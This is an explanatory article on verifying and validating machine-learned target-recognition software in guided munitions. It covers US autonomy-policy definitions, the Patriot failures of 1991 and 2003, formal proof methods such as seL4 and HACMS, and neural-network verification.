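# Verification and validation of AI software in precision-guided munitions

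## What is a guided munition with AI in it, and what does it mean to assure one?

A guided munition is a missile, bomb, shell or single-use drone that can correct its course towards a target after release. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. For most of that time, a person chose the target and the electronics only steered the weapon to it by following a laser spot, a set of coordinates or a heat source. Some newer munitions also carry machine-learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. After launch, this software can find an object in the sensor's picture, classify it and track it. Before putting such a weapon into service, officials need grounds for believing that the software will behave acceptably. Verification and validation are the two main kinds of checks that provide those grounds.

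### The parts, and where machine learning sits

Navigation estimates the munition's position and direction of travel, usually from satellite signals and motion sensors. Sensing builds a picture of the scene ahead with a camera, infrared imager or radar, housed in a unit called the seeker. Target recognition identifies the objects in that picture and determines which, if any, the munition may attack. Guidance turns the chosen target's position into steering commands. Arming and fuzing keep the warhead safe until the munition is clear of its launcher, and set it off at the right moment. A data link, if the munition has one, sends pictures and status to an operator and orders to the munition.

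Guided munitions use machine learning mainly for target recognition, and the component that identifies objects is called the recognition model. Navigation is the other common use. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Many of those drones are effectively munitions because they attack by crashing into their targets. *Defining Autonomy* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest yet to a machine that finds and attacks targets entirely by itself. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten automatically identify battlefield targets, according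 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

How much these systems do without a person is harder to establish. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Experts consulted by the German news agency DPA in November 2026 saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. All such claims call for caution because public information often doesn't show how far a human took part in a given attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A maker's or ministry's announcement about a munition's software is therefore weak evidence of what the software does, and even weaker evidence of how well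 it works.

### An example munition and its commander

A fictional weapon, called the example munition here, makes the problem easier to follow. A unit releases it towards a marked area where scouts have reported enemy armour. The munition searches that area for up to 20 minutes and strikes if its recognition model finds an armoured vehicle.

The commander's intent is narrower than that description. She wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles that can still fight, inside the marked area and within the 20 minutes. She does not want to hit a tractor, a bus, an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out hull or a vehicle from her own side. If the munition finds no suitable target, she wants the flight to end without an attack. Some of these distinctions are hard to see from above. For example, a tank whose crew has just surrendered may look much like one whose crew has not. According to IBTimes UK, Georgia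 Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made a similar point about context to the American broadcaster NPR and called the risk of misidentification "incredibly high". This is her expert judgement, and the IBTimes UK article gives no error rate to support it.

The standard term for the outcome the commander fears is unintended engagement. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons. It defines the term as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The example munition could therefore recognise a tank correctly, hit it and still produce an unintended engagement if the tank stood beside a full bus.

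### Verification, validation, testing and assurance

Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do and must never do. Validation means checking that the weapon does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The specification can be wrong, so a weapon whose software passes verification can still fail validation.

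Suppose the specification for the example munition requires the recognition model to find at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles in a fixed library of test pictures. The model finds 97 and passes, but every picture in the library was taken in summer. In February, when armoured vehicles are covered in snow and netting and their engines are cold, the model finds only one in three. It also mistakes a few snow-covered harvesters for armoured vehicles. The software has passed verification but failed validation, and further checks against the same specification would not reveal the problem.

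A munition can also appear to pass validation when it would fail verification. The specification requires the search to stop after 20 minutes, because friendly troops may enter the area after that. A programming fault restarts the clock whenever the munition loses its satellite signal. In the field trials, every round finds a target within 12 minutes, and the crews report that the weapon does what they need. A reviewer who compared the code with the specification would quickly reject it, but the trials missed the fault because no search lasted long enough to expose it.

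Test and evaluation is the official programme of trials that informs the decision to field a weapon. In developmental testing, engineers find out whether the design works. In operational testing, soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions. Test and evaluation contributes to both verification and validation but replaces neither, since much verification is done at a desk. The Department of Defense requires all of these activities for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive's glossary only expands the abbreviations "V&V" and "T&E" and doesn't define the terms. Each programme therefore has to draw its own distinction between a wrong specification and wrong software.

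Assurance is the wider activity of gathering such evidence, and arguing from it, until confidence in the weapon is justified. The directive's own phrase is "sufficient confidence", and it attaches to three matters:

- that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- that it completes its attacks within the time, the area and the other limits that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator;
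- that it is robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small.

No figure accompanies the word "sufficient". The glossary does close off one easy answer, though. Minimising failure, as the Department of Defense use the phrase, means bringing the risk of unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. A munition that never attacked anything would have a spotless safety record and would fail the standard. Anyone who assures the example munition has to show two things that pull against each other, because a recognition model that accepts only the clearest pictures of tanks will spare more harvesters and miss more tanks. (What the specification ought to count as a correct output is a question of its own.)

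The snow example also depends on whether winter was among the operating conditions, the stated range of terrain, weather, targets, countermeasures and duration for which someone claims that the weapon works. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the US national security agencies, defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. If the example munition's stated conditions cover only summer, its February results count against its robustness but don't affect the reliability claim. Narrower conditions make a reliability claim easier to support but less useful to a commander who needs the weapon in winter.

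### Semi-autonomous or autonomous

How much the recognition model has to get right depends on what a person has decided before the munition begins its search. The US Department of Defense categorizes weapons on the same basis. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify objects and home in on the target by itself, as long as the operator chooses the target.

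Munitions that lock on after launch do not fit neatly into either category. The operator fires in a direction, the seeker switches on during flight, and the munition homes in on what it finds. The patch of ground or sky the seeker covers when it switches on is called its acquisition basket. The directive counts these weapons as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones the operator selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) accordingly lists certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous.

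A further definition decides where the example munition falls. A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A class of target does not qualify, and neither does a model of tank. Take three ways of using the same weapon:

- An operator watches six tanks halt at the edge of a wood, draws the marked area tightly around them and releases the munition at once. She has selected a specific group, and with sound procedures the use is semi-autonomous.
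- The commander knows only that armour is crossing the area, and releases the munition against whatever armoured vehicles it finds there. "Armoured vehicles" is a class, so the munition does the selecting and counts as autonomous. This is the use for which its makers intend it.
- The munition sends back a picture by data link. If it waits for the operator to choose the target, the use is semi-autonomous. If it attacks unless she stops it, it is an autonomous weapon under supervision, and the directive still counts it as autonomous.

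All three can use identical hardware and the same recognition model, but they differ in how much they rely on the model. A model that confuses tanks with harvesters may do no harm when six tanks and little else are in view, because the crew's procedures have kept harvesters out of view. The same weakness can kill a farmer during a 20-minute search of open country, so evidence from the first use does not carry over to the second. The directive's wording for lock-on-after-launch munitions also leaves a gap, since "maximize" sets no minimum. If the flight is long and the six tanks drive off, the highest probability the procedures can achieve may still be poor. In the United States, a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for the purposes of senior approval.

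### Has a later text changed the definitions?

The core definition has hardly changed since the directive's first edition in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, a note from that time, gives the original wording, which had "a human operator" where the 2023 edition has "an operator". Some commentators still quote the older phrase. The difference seems to be stylistic, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

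In June 2026, however, the White House ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. As of early December 2026, no reissued text was publicly known. The directive may still have changed, because the law, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days, which is not the same as publishing it. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 wording is the one to use.

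Commentators disagree about how much the revision should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite. CSIS wants the definition to cover not only the munition but also the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to it. The present text may already partly address the munition. If command software rather than a person chose the target, then no operator selected it, and it is doubtful that the munition counts as semi-autonomous. The proposal would matter more for the command software, which people seldom think of as a weapon.

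No international definition is available to replace the directive's. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva agreed only to continue the discussions for two more years, according to A News.

### Why munitions are a hard case

A munition flies only once, so confidence in any single round has to come from checks on its software before launch and from the record of similar rounds. Engineers who assure a driverless car can also follow the same vehicle for years, recall it and repair it.

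The munition is also out of its operator's reach for much of the time, because jamming, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth all cut the link between them. CSIS treat that weakness as the main argument for putting more autonomy on board. This is a problem for assurance, because armed forces most want the recognition model in the places where nobody can correct it. The White House memorandum calls for controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Once the example munition loses its link, the only corrections left are those that engineers built in beforehand, such as the limits on area and time. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits may either break off or request input from the operator, but without a link it can only break off.

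Test firings are expensive because each one destroys the munition and yields only one result, against one target, in one place and one kind of weather. Engineers can carry the seeker past targets on an aircraft, or feed the software recorded and simulated scenes, to collect thousands of results for the price of a few shots. These results are better evidence about the recognition model than about the complete weapon, and their value depends on how closely the scenes resemble the battlefield. Combat use only partly fills this gap. The Department of Defense calls for data collection and monitoring after fielding, but a munition destroys its memory when it strikes its target, so without a data link there may be no record of what its seeker detected.

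Bad weather can cause a recognition model to fail, and an enemy can also set out to defeat the weapon. After watching a few attacks, the enemy can change how vehicles look, put out decoys or interfere with navigation. The Department of Defense counts the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys as failures of the weapon, along with coding errors. A test result describes performance against the countermeasures that the testers thought of before the enemy had seen the weapon. To address this, the directive requires tests to confirm that programmers can rapidly retrain or reprogram the software on new data. After each update, the munition runs software that differs somewhat from the version that passed the earlier trials.

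## What would count as correct behaviour for this software?

The commander knows what she wants the example munition to do, but nobody can check the software against her intent until someone turns it into a specification. The specification must be exact enough that two people comparing the software with it would reach the same verdict. Parts of her intent are easy to specify this exactly, but the part the recognition model handles is not, however carefully it is drafted.

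### Correctness as a relation between inputs and outputs

A program is functionally correct if it gives the output its specification requires for every permitted input. The precondition states what must be true of the input. The postcondition states what must then be true of the output. Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and f(x) for the program's output on input x. Functional correctness is then the claim:

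For every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, f(x)) is true.

A small routine in the example munition calculates how many seconds of search time remain. Its precondition is that the clock reading falls between the moment of release and 24 hours later. Its postcondition is that the output equals 1,200 minus the seconds since release, or zero if that number is negative. A wrong output for even one permitted reading makes the routine incorrect, however many other readings give right ones. The definition sets no requirement for readings outside the precondition, so the routine can return nonsense for them and still count as correct. Anyone assessing a claim that a program is correct therefore needs to know which inputs the precondition excludes.

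Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a specification can also be a set of rules that the computation must follow. In either form, someone must write down what the software should do before anyone can verify it.

### What must never happen, and what must

Flight software reads sensors and issues commands throughout the flight, so its specification has to describe whole flights rather than a single output. Computer scientists divide such requirements into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the munition never strikes outside the marked area. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later in the flight can undo it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that the munition eventually strikes a suitable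 target in its view. An unfinished flight cannot violate a liveness property, because the required event may still happen.

A munition that never leaves its box is useless, but it would satisfy a specification made up only of safety properties that forbid actions, because it never strikes a bus, strikes too late or arms too early.

"Strike within a minute of finding a suitable target" requires action but is still strictly a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the munition has failed. A munition left in its box meets this requirement because it never finds a target, unless the specification also requires it to fly and search. In practice, it matters that some clauses require action, as the Department of Defense does when it rules out never engaging as a way to minimise failure.

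### Four clauses for the example munition

A first draft of the specification might contain these clauses:

1. The munition strikes only at points inside the marked area.
2. It ends its search, and makes no strike, once 20 minutes have passed since release.
3. It arms only after every condition on an approved list holds.
4. It strikes only armoured vehicles of the enemy.

Clause 1 is already almost mathematical. The area is a polygon on a map, the aim point is a pair of coordinates, and simple geometry determines whether the point lies inside the polygon. But the software can only estimate its position, and jamming can make that estimate wrong. The clause therefore needs a precondition that limits the navigation error to a stated number of metres. Trials are needed to test whether that precondition holds over a real battlefield.

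Clause 2 compares two numbers, and its author has to specify which two. The clause says "since release" because a limit of "20 minutes of searching" would let a programmer defend the fault described earlier, in which the clock restarts after each loss of the satellite signal.

Clause 3 is a list of conditions joined by "and", which any programmer can express. Getting it right is harder, because somebody has to think of every condition that belongs on the list, and the software can check each one only through a sensor that can fail. Once the list exists, though, a reviewer can tell whether the code follows it. Clauses 1 to 3 are all candidates for mathematical proof.

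Clause 4 has the same form as the others and requires any object the munition strikes to be an enemy armoured vehicle. The recognition model, however, receives a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point in the picture. A complete specification would have to state, for every possible grid, whether it shows an enemy armoured vehicle. Nobody can write that rule, and if engineers could, they would not need to train a model. Listing the answer for every grid is also impossible, because even a picture of 64 by 64 points in 256 shades of grey can take about 10^9,864 different forms.

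In machine learning, Kroll and Berzins explain, the choice of training data and training objective defines the specification only by induction. They ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Engineers show the model labelled pictures, and it generalises from them. The labels fix the right answer only for those pictures. They also contain decisions, perhaps made without much thought, such as whether a burnt-out hull counts as an armoured vehicle.

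Even a perfect rule for recognising tanks would not be enough, because whether a tank is "enemy" and "able to fight" may not show in the picture. A good decoy, a tank that the commander's own side captured yesterday, or the surrendered crew's tank mentioned earlier may produce the same grid of numbers as a legitimate target. Any answer the software gives for that grid will be wrong in at least one case. So no software that decides from the picture alone can be functionally correct with respect to clause 4.

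### An error rate in place of a definition

The usual way out is to replace clause 4 with two limits that apply under stated operating conditions:

- Of the objects that are not enemy armoured vehicles, the model accepts no more than a given share.
- Of the objects that are, the model misses no more than a given share.

The second limit is there to catch a model that rejects everything.

Testers can check this substitute because they can know what each object in a trial really was. But the specification no longer requires a correct answer for every input, and the number of wrong answers depends on what the munition encounters. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 1,000 during a trial. If one in 1,000 of those vehicles was an ambulance, the model may have been wrong about every ambulance and right about all the others. A careful specification would therefore set separate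 error limits for the objects that matter most.

Whether errors are counted per vehicle or per flight matters just as much. Suppose again that the limit is one false acceptance per 1,000 civilian vehicles, and that the munition examines 40 of them during its search. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 per cent, which is roughly one flight in 25.

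The 2023 directive sets no numerical limits, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon, wording that fits clauses 1 to 3 well. For the AI elements, the directive calls for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles, which are a much looser basis for setting limits.

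### Dhahran, 1991

Two episodes involving Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, show very different ways software can go wrong. Patriot consists of radars, control stations and interceptor missiles. Programmers wrote the rules at issue rather than training a model to learn them, so it is easier to see what the software was supposed to do.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The attack wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot was fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the air base was working, but its radar was searching in the wrong place.

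The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, explains how this came about. After detecting a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be at the next look and examined only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on time. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel's article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) sets out the mathematics. The stored value of one tenth was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error comes to 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

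The auditors calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the shift reaches half the range gate and the system can no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere the audit gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large for the system to track a Scud.

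Rounding alone does not explain the miss, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and subtraction removes nearly all of an error that both times share. Skeel reports that when programmers adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software could then subtract a time from the old conversion from a time produced by the new one. After 100 hours, two pulses one second apart would seem to be 1.3433 seconds apart. Skeel does not say who told him this, so it is weaker evidence than the audit's arithmetic, but it explains why the errors did not cancel, which the audit leaves unclear. On his account, the Dhahran failure was due to a coding fault introduced by an improvement to the software.

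Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. Had the specification stated that limit as a precondition, the software might have counted as correct at Dhahran in the narrow sense, because it had been running for 100 hours. The crews had no such number. Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

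### Kuwait and Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

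Other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's crew did not know that their identification system, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Australian Army's website The Cove concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

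In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the aircraft was mislabelled as a "tactical ballistic missile", according to the Army Research Laboratory study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake.

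The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success: Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. On the friendly-fire incidents, the board found three shortfalls:

- The coded identification system performed very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown.
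- Air-defence systems did not share and match their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software were "a poor match" to the conditions of the war.

The third finding is the most relevant to the specification. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days it encountered nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British, but the general criteria did not use this fact.

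The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in all, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. A system could therefore have met a requirement written per flight even though no commander would accept its error rate per engagement.

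If the code had followed its specification exactly, the radar at Dhahran would have looked in the right place, but the software in Kuwait would still have classified the Tornado as a missile because its descent met the criteria. Verification could have caught the timing fault at Dhahran, but only validation, checking whether the criteria suited a sky full of friendly aircraft, could have caught the Tornado misclassification. It is unclear from public accounts whether, in the F/A-18 case, the code departed from its criteria or the criteria themselves were wrong. Hawley notes that operational tests had already shown the automated logic misclassifying targets, and that later upgrades did not fully fix this. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to determine exact causes.

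The test is harder to apply to a recognition model, because the training examples serve as much of its specification. If the example munition mistakes a snow-covered harvester for a tank because its training examples included no snow, a reviewer may find no faulty line of code. The fault is in the choice of examples, much as Patriot's was in the choice of criteria.

### What trustworthiness adds

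A program is correct if it meets its specification, whether or not anyone knows that it does. Trustworthiness is justified confidence that the system will behave acceptably, so it requires evidence. It also involves robustness, security and safety, which correctness alone does not guarantee. Robustness is acceptable behaviour on inputs outside the precondition. Security is protection against an enemy who chooses the inputs or tampers with the software. Safety, in the everyday sense, is the avoidance of harm to people, including harm that the specification failed to forbid.

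Trust is only an attitude, and operators can trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, even though tests had already given reasons for doubt. Conversely, Kroll and Berzins warn that operators may ignore or disable a system they do not trust, and so lose its benefits.

Official US documents divide trustworthiness into different components. The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive repeats these principles and also requires weapons to have system safety, cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The White House memorandum of 2026 defines reliability, robustness and controllability, among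 other terms.

All three texts include reliability and some power to stop a system that misbehaves, described as governability, controllability or terminating an engagement. The principles and the directive's weapon requirements also call for methods and data that people can audit.

The policy documents differ on what should happen outside the intended use. The 2020 principle of reliability calls for testing "within those defined uses". The directive also requires AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the White House's definition of robustness extends to circumstances outside the intended conditions. The principles also give bias its own heading, while the directive's technical requirements for weapons do not. In a recognition model, bias could mean that most false acceptances involve one kind of farm truck that is common in one region.

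Some of the attributes are not properties of software. "Responsible" describes the judgement and care of the department's staff, so no test of the recognition model can establish it. The same is true of much of a 2021 Pentagon memo, whose six tenets of responsible AI stress oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to KJZZ. Such attributes affect a weapon only if someone turns them into requirements a programme must meet. In the congressional auditors' survey of ten military AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

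## What can be proved mathematically about the software?

A proof shows what software will do on every input that the precondition permits, not just on the one input that a test runs. Clauses 1 to 3 of the example munition's specification are exact enough for proof. Formal methods, the techniques that produce such proofs, now work on ordinary code of useful size, and engineers have flown a helicopter running software verified this way. These methods also work on neural networks, the usual form of a recognition model, but only for properties that someone can write down.

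### Model checking

A model checker takes a description of a system's states and the steps between them, then checks every state the system can reach against a requirement. If a state breaks the requirement, the tool prints the steps that led there. If the tool checks every reachable state without finding a violation, the requirement always holds.

A model checker would catch the example munition's faulty search clock. The clock's state consists of the true number of seconds since release, the number the clock shows, and whether the munition has a satellite signal. Up to second 1,201 of a flight, there are at most 1,202 × 1,201 × 2 combinations, or about 2.9 million, which a computer can easily check. The tool tries both signal and no signal at every second. It would soon find a flight in which the signal drops out at second 600, the clock returns to zero, and the munition is still searching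 at second 1,201, which never happened in the field trials.

Each extra variable multiplies the number of states, so complete flight software usually has far too many to check. Engineers therefore check one small component, or a simplified model of a larger one, and miss any fault that the simplification leaves out. Even so, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), Amazon's cloud-computing engineers adopted the method because testing could not find subtle design errors, and a one-in-a-million event happens every second in a system as large as theirs.

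### Machine-checked proof and the seL4 kernel

When software has too many states to check one by one, people can write a mathematical proof that covers all of them, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges, keeps other programs apart and passes messages between them.

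The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires for every input. They also proved that it enforces its access rules, that it can keep separate partitions from leaking information to each other, and that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the source code. The proofs took far more work than writing the kernel. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof has 480,000, and that design and coding took two person-years while the proof took 11. The kernel lost little speed, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, compared with 206 for a competing kernel without such proofs.

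A proof holds only if its assumptions do, as tests of the CompCert compiler showed. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and CompCert's makers proved that its instructions keep the code's meaning. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the assumed model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no case in which the proved middle of the compiler produced wrong code. These results are strong evidence for the proof, and they suggest that an assessor can look for faults in the parts a proof does not cover and in its assumptions.

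### HACMS: proved software under attack

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme's researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and at the end of each phase. They had the source code and all the documents.

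At the start, the Red Team took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then replaced most of its software and proved three things about the new version:

- It is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks.
- It drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it, which is a liveness property.

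The Red Team spent six weeks on the new version and could not break in. In the second phase, the researchers made the test harder by putting an unproved camera application in its own partition on seL4 and giving the hackers full control of that partition. During a quadcopter flight the hackers destroyed the camera application, but the flight-critical functions kept working. DARPA (2025) reports that a final attack on Little Bird, in flight with two test pilots on board, also failed. In August 2021 the quadcopter withstood hackers at the DEF CON security conference, according to *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

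Most of these accounts come from the programme's sponsor and participants, and a failed six-week attack does not prove that the software is secure. The comparison before and after the rebuild is useful because the hackers had six weeks and the source code each time, but it is imperfect because the researchers had changed the quadcopter's hardware as well as its software, fitting a slightly more powerful processor and later a second one. The results also do not cover everything a battlefield enemy might try. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical tampering, and the third proof applies only to messages that arrive, so jamming can still cut the vehicle off.

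The sacrificed camera application is the part of HACMS that matters most for a munition with a recognition model. The researchers proved that its failure could not spread, but not that it interpreted pictures correctly. In a later DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) similarly ran unmodified software for a team of surveillance drones inside an isolated partition on seL4, in a simulation that included the real computer hardware. In the example munition, a recognition model isolated in this way could not reset the clock or redraw the marked area, but it could still label a harvester as a tank.

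### How a verifier reasons about a neural network

A neural network is a long formula. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and after that the formula no longer changes, so mathematicians can prove things about it.

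The property to prove has two parts, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the input specification and the output specification. They correspond to the precondition and postcondition of ordinary code.

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The input constraint is that x lies between −1 and 1. The output constraint to prove is that y is at most 1.

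The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges through the formula layer by layer:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so −x does too.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to settle the question. It allows both units to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen because one requires x = 1 and the other requires x = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on x.

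Case splitting restores the link. Divide the range at x = 0 and calculate the bounds again for each half:

- If x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, and ReLU(−x) is 0. So y lies between 0 and 1.
- If x lies between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, and ReLU(−x) is −x. So y again lies between 0 and 1.

Every permitted x falls in one of the halves, so y is at most 1 and the proof is complete.

Bounding each unit with a sloping line instead of a fixed number can avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because the lines preserve how each unit depends on the input. Modern tools calculate such bounds first, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and then recalculate them for each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

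A verifier can return three results, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. If the property in the example were "y is at most 0.9", the verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network once. An inconclusive result usually means that the verifier reached its time limit, and an assessor cannot count it for or against the network.

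Verification can run out of time because each ReLU unit can be on or off. A network with n units therefore has up to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. Practical tools depend on tight bounds to show that most units are always on or always off within the permitted inputs, which leaves far fewer to split into separate cases.

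### ACAS Xu, the first realistic case

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then compressed the table into 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. An earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of samples can rule out a fault in the untested cases between them.

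In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a new tool that handled ReLU units directly. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set limit when another aircraft is far away and much slower. The tool proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also proved, in about eight hours, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified set of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead.

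Two of the failures are as informative as the proofs. After 11 hours, the tool found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. Verification can reveal a bad specification only if somebody checks whether the counterexamples matter.

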